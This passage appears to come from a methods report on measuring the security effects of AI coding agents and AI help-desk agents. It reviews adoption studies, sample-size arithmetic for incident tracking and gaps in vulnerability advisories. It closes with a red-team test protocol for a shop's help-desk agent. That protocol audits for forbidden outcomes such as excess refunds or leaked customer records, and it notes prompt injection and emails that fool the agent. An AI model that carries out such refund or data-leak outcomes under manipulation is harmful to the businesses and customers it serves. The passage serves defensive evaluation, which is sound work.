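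Comparing a project before and after it adopts an AI agent can greatly exaggerate the agent's effect. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that total commits in four projects rose from 151 to 752 after they adopted an agent, but warns against treating such increases as the agent's effect. A project may adopt a coding agent because its developers are about to do a lot of work.

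*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied public code projects that adopted AI tools at different times. It compared 401 projects whose first visible AI tool was a coding agent with 606 matched controls, and 117 projects that had already used AI coding tools with 73 matched controls. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by about 18% in the first group and 19% in the second, although the second increase was not statistically significant.

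The projects chose when to adopt agents, so even careful matching may have missed differences between them and the comparison projects. In the group that had already used AI tools, code complexity was higher than expected two months before adoption, which suggests that some of the increase began before the agents were in use. The warnings also covered code quality in general, and nobody checked whether attackers could exploit the code.

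*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) divides the same adopters by whether their repositories contained instructions for AI tools, and associates those instructions with a smaller loss of quality. But projects with instructions were also much more popular and active, so their developers may have had better engineering habits generally. Another rollout study, *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), follows Java projects for six months before and after adoption and measures design flaws per thousand lines, which makes wordy code look better.

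Random order would remove most of these differences at the retail chain, but some problems would remain. Attackers who fail against the agent might turn to shops that still use the old help desk, making the agent look safer than it is. A flaw in shared software could also affect both groups. And if the chain installs better logging along with the agent, it may detect attacks it would have missed before.

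### Tracking exploitation for several years

The third design measures actual break-ins. Several companies, or an insurer that covers them, would register deployments when they start and follow each until it closes. Investigators would check every suspected incident the same way in both groups and record its cause and cost. The study would report confirmed incidents and losses per 1,000 deployment-years, where a deployment-year is one deployment running for one year.

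Existing records only approximate the net effect of an AI deployment, since CISA's catalogue counts flaws rather than affected organisations, and VulnCheck's OpenEMR servers were decoys. Researchers could set up pairs of decoy help desks, one with an AI agent and one without, although attackers who recognised a decoy might leave.

Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of deployment-years needed in each is

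n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

The two rates are r₁ and r₂. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 incidents per 1,000 deployments a year, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.005 + 0.010) / (0.005)² ≈ 4,700

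That is 4,700 deployment-years in each group, with about 24 incidents expected without AI and 47 with it. Detecting a smaller difference requires far more data.

| Incidents per 1,000 a year without AI | With AI | Deployment-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 900 |
| 5 | 10 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15,700 |
| 5 | 6 | 86,000 |

A single shop could not collect this much data. If 100 shops ran the agent for a year without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 incidents per 1,000 shops a year.

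Following 1,600 deployments in each group for three years would be enough to detect a doubling, but only if incidents were independent. They may not be, since attackers can use one framework flaw against hundreds of customers in the same week. If deployments came in groups of 50 on a shared platform, with a correlation of just 0.02 between incidents in the same group, the required number would nearly double:

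4,700 × (1 + 49 × 0.02) ≈ 9,300

Undetected attacks are harder to correct for. Suppose the true rate is 10 attacks per 1,000 in both groups, but the companies detect half the attacks on ordinary help desks and 80% of those on agents. They would record 5 attacks per 1,000 for ordinary help desks and 8 for agents, making agents appear 60% more dangerous. Investigators could estimate the detection rates by staging harmless attacks on both groups and counting how many the companies notice.

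### The records that are missing

Public advisories lack much of the information these studies need. Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's advisories have fields for the affected package, its versions and the severity, but none for AI involvement, so they had to classify 133 packages by hand. Dam and Neumaier found in 2022 that CVE records didn't even identify packages or code repositories reliably.

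| Record needed | GitHub advisories | CVE records studied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | No structured field | No structured field |
| Origin of the faulty code | Sometimes a link to the fix | Unstructured links |
| Permissions in each deployment | Absent | Absent |
| Versions in use | Affected versions, not how many people run them | Product details, often incomplete |
| Time to patch | Publication dates, not installation dates | Publication dates, not installation dates |

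"AI involvement" should be recorded in several fields, because an AI product may contain the flaw, or a coding agent may have introduced it, found it or fixed it. A single checkbox would group Mozilla's AI-assisted repairs with PraisonAI's faulty access checks. Segal and colleagues propose a field that separates generating code from reviewing, testing and documenting it, and records who accepted the change. Developers would also need to preserve this information when they combine commits.

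The choice of advisory date can distort measurements of patching time. Segal and colleagues found that the median wait between a project publishing an advisory and GitHub reviewing it rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. At the September median, a study that measured patching time from GitHub's review would miss about six weeks in which attackers could already read the project's advisory.

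Companies would have to supply the permissions, versions and installation dates, since no public advisory could list them for every deployment. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defines two useful measures for such records. Deployment coverage is the share of published vulnerabilities that an operator has patched in the software it runs. Escape rate is the share of vulnerabilities that people first discover after release. Neither measure shows whether anyone exploited a flaw, but together with incident records they would help explain why one group had more break-ins.

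### A protocol for the help desk

The shop could run a useful test before giving the agent access to real money:

1. List the forbidden outcomes, such as refunding more than the purchase price, refunding an order twice or showing one customer another's records.
2. Set up the old and new help desks with the same invented customers and a dummy payment service. Include employees in the old version, and tell them that tests will take place but not when.
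3. Record every version, permission and dependency, and who or what wrote each part of the code.
4. Have two independent teams audit each version, using unrelated AI models if they use any. Give each audit the same limits, for example 40 hours, $2,000 and 200 messages.
5. Ask a judge who doesn't know the version to confirm each forbidden outcome. Repeat each successful attack 20 times to estimate how often it works.
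6. Estimate the unseen ordinary flaws in each version from the overlap between its two audits. Keep prompt injection separate.
7. Fix what the audits found and test both versions again with new attacks.
8. Introduce the agent gradually, and send incident and patching records to a larger study.

The shop should decide in advance how large a difference matters. These invented results show how it could classify the outcome.

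| Result | Paths only in old version | Paths in both | Paths only in agent version | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface added | 1 | 5 | 8 | $2,000 → $5,000 |
| Surface removed | 8 | 5 | 1 | $5,000 → $2,000 |
| Surface moved | 6 | 5 | 6 | $3,000 → $3,000 |
| Surface added, harm reduced | 1 | 5 | 8 | $5,000 → $2,000 |

The expected loss depends on a guess about how often attackers will try each path, so the shop should calculate it for several plausible numbers of attempts. If the agent looks worse only when attackers send 10,000 emails a year, the shop could limit how many requests each sender can make.

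In the third row, employees no longer fall for six kinds of lie, but six kinds of email now fool the agent. The totals are the same, but the shop has to defend different places. Andročec's security paragraph similarly reduced the flaws in the applications' own code but brought in more vulnerable packages.

If the shop considers a change of up to $500 a year unimportant, it can conclude that the attack surface merely moved only if the whole plausible range for the change in loss lies between −$500 and +$500 and the attack paths clearly differ. A range from −$3,000 to +$4,000 would show no clear difference in loss, but it would be inconclusive, and the shop would need more testing before choosing a row.
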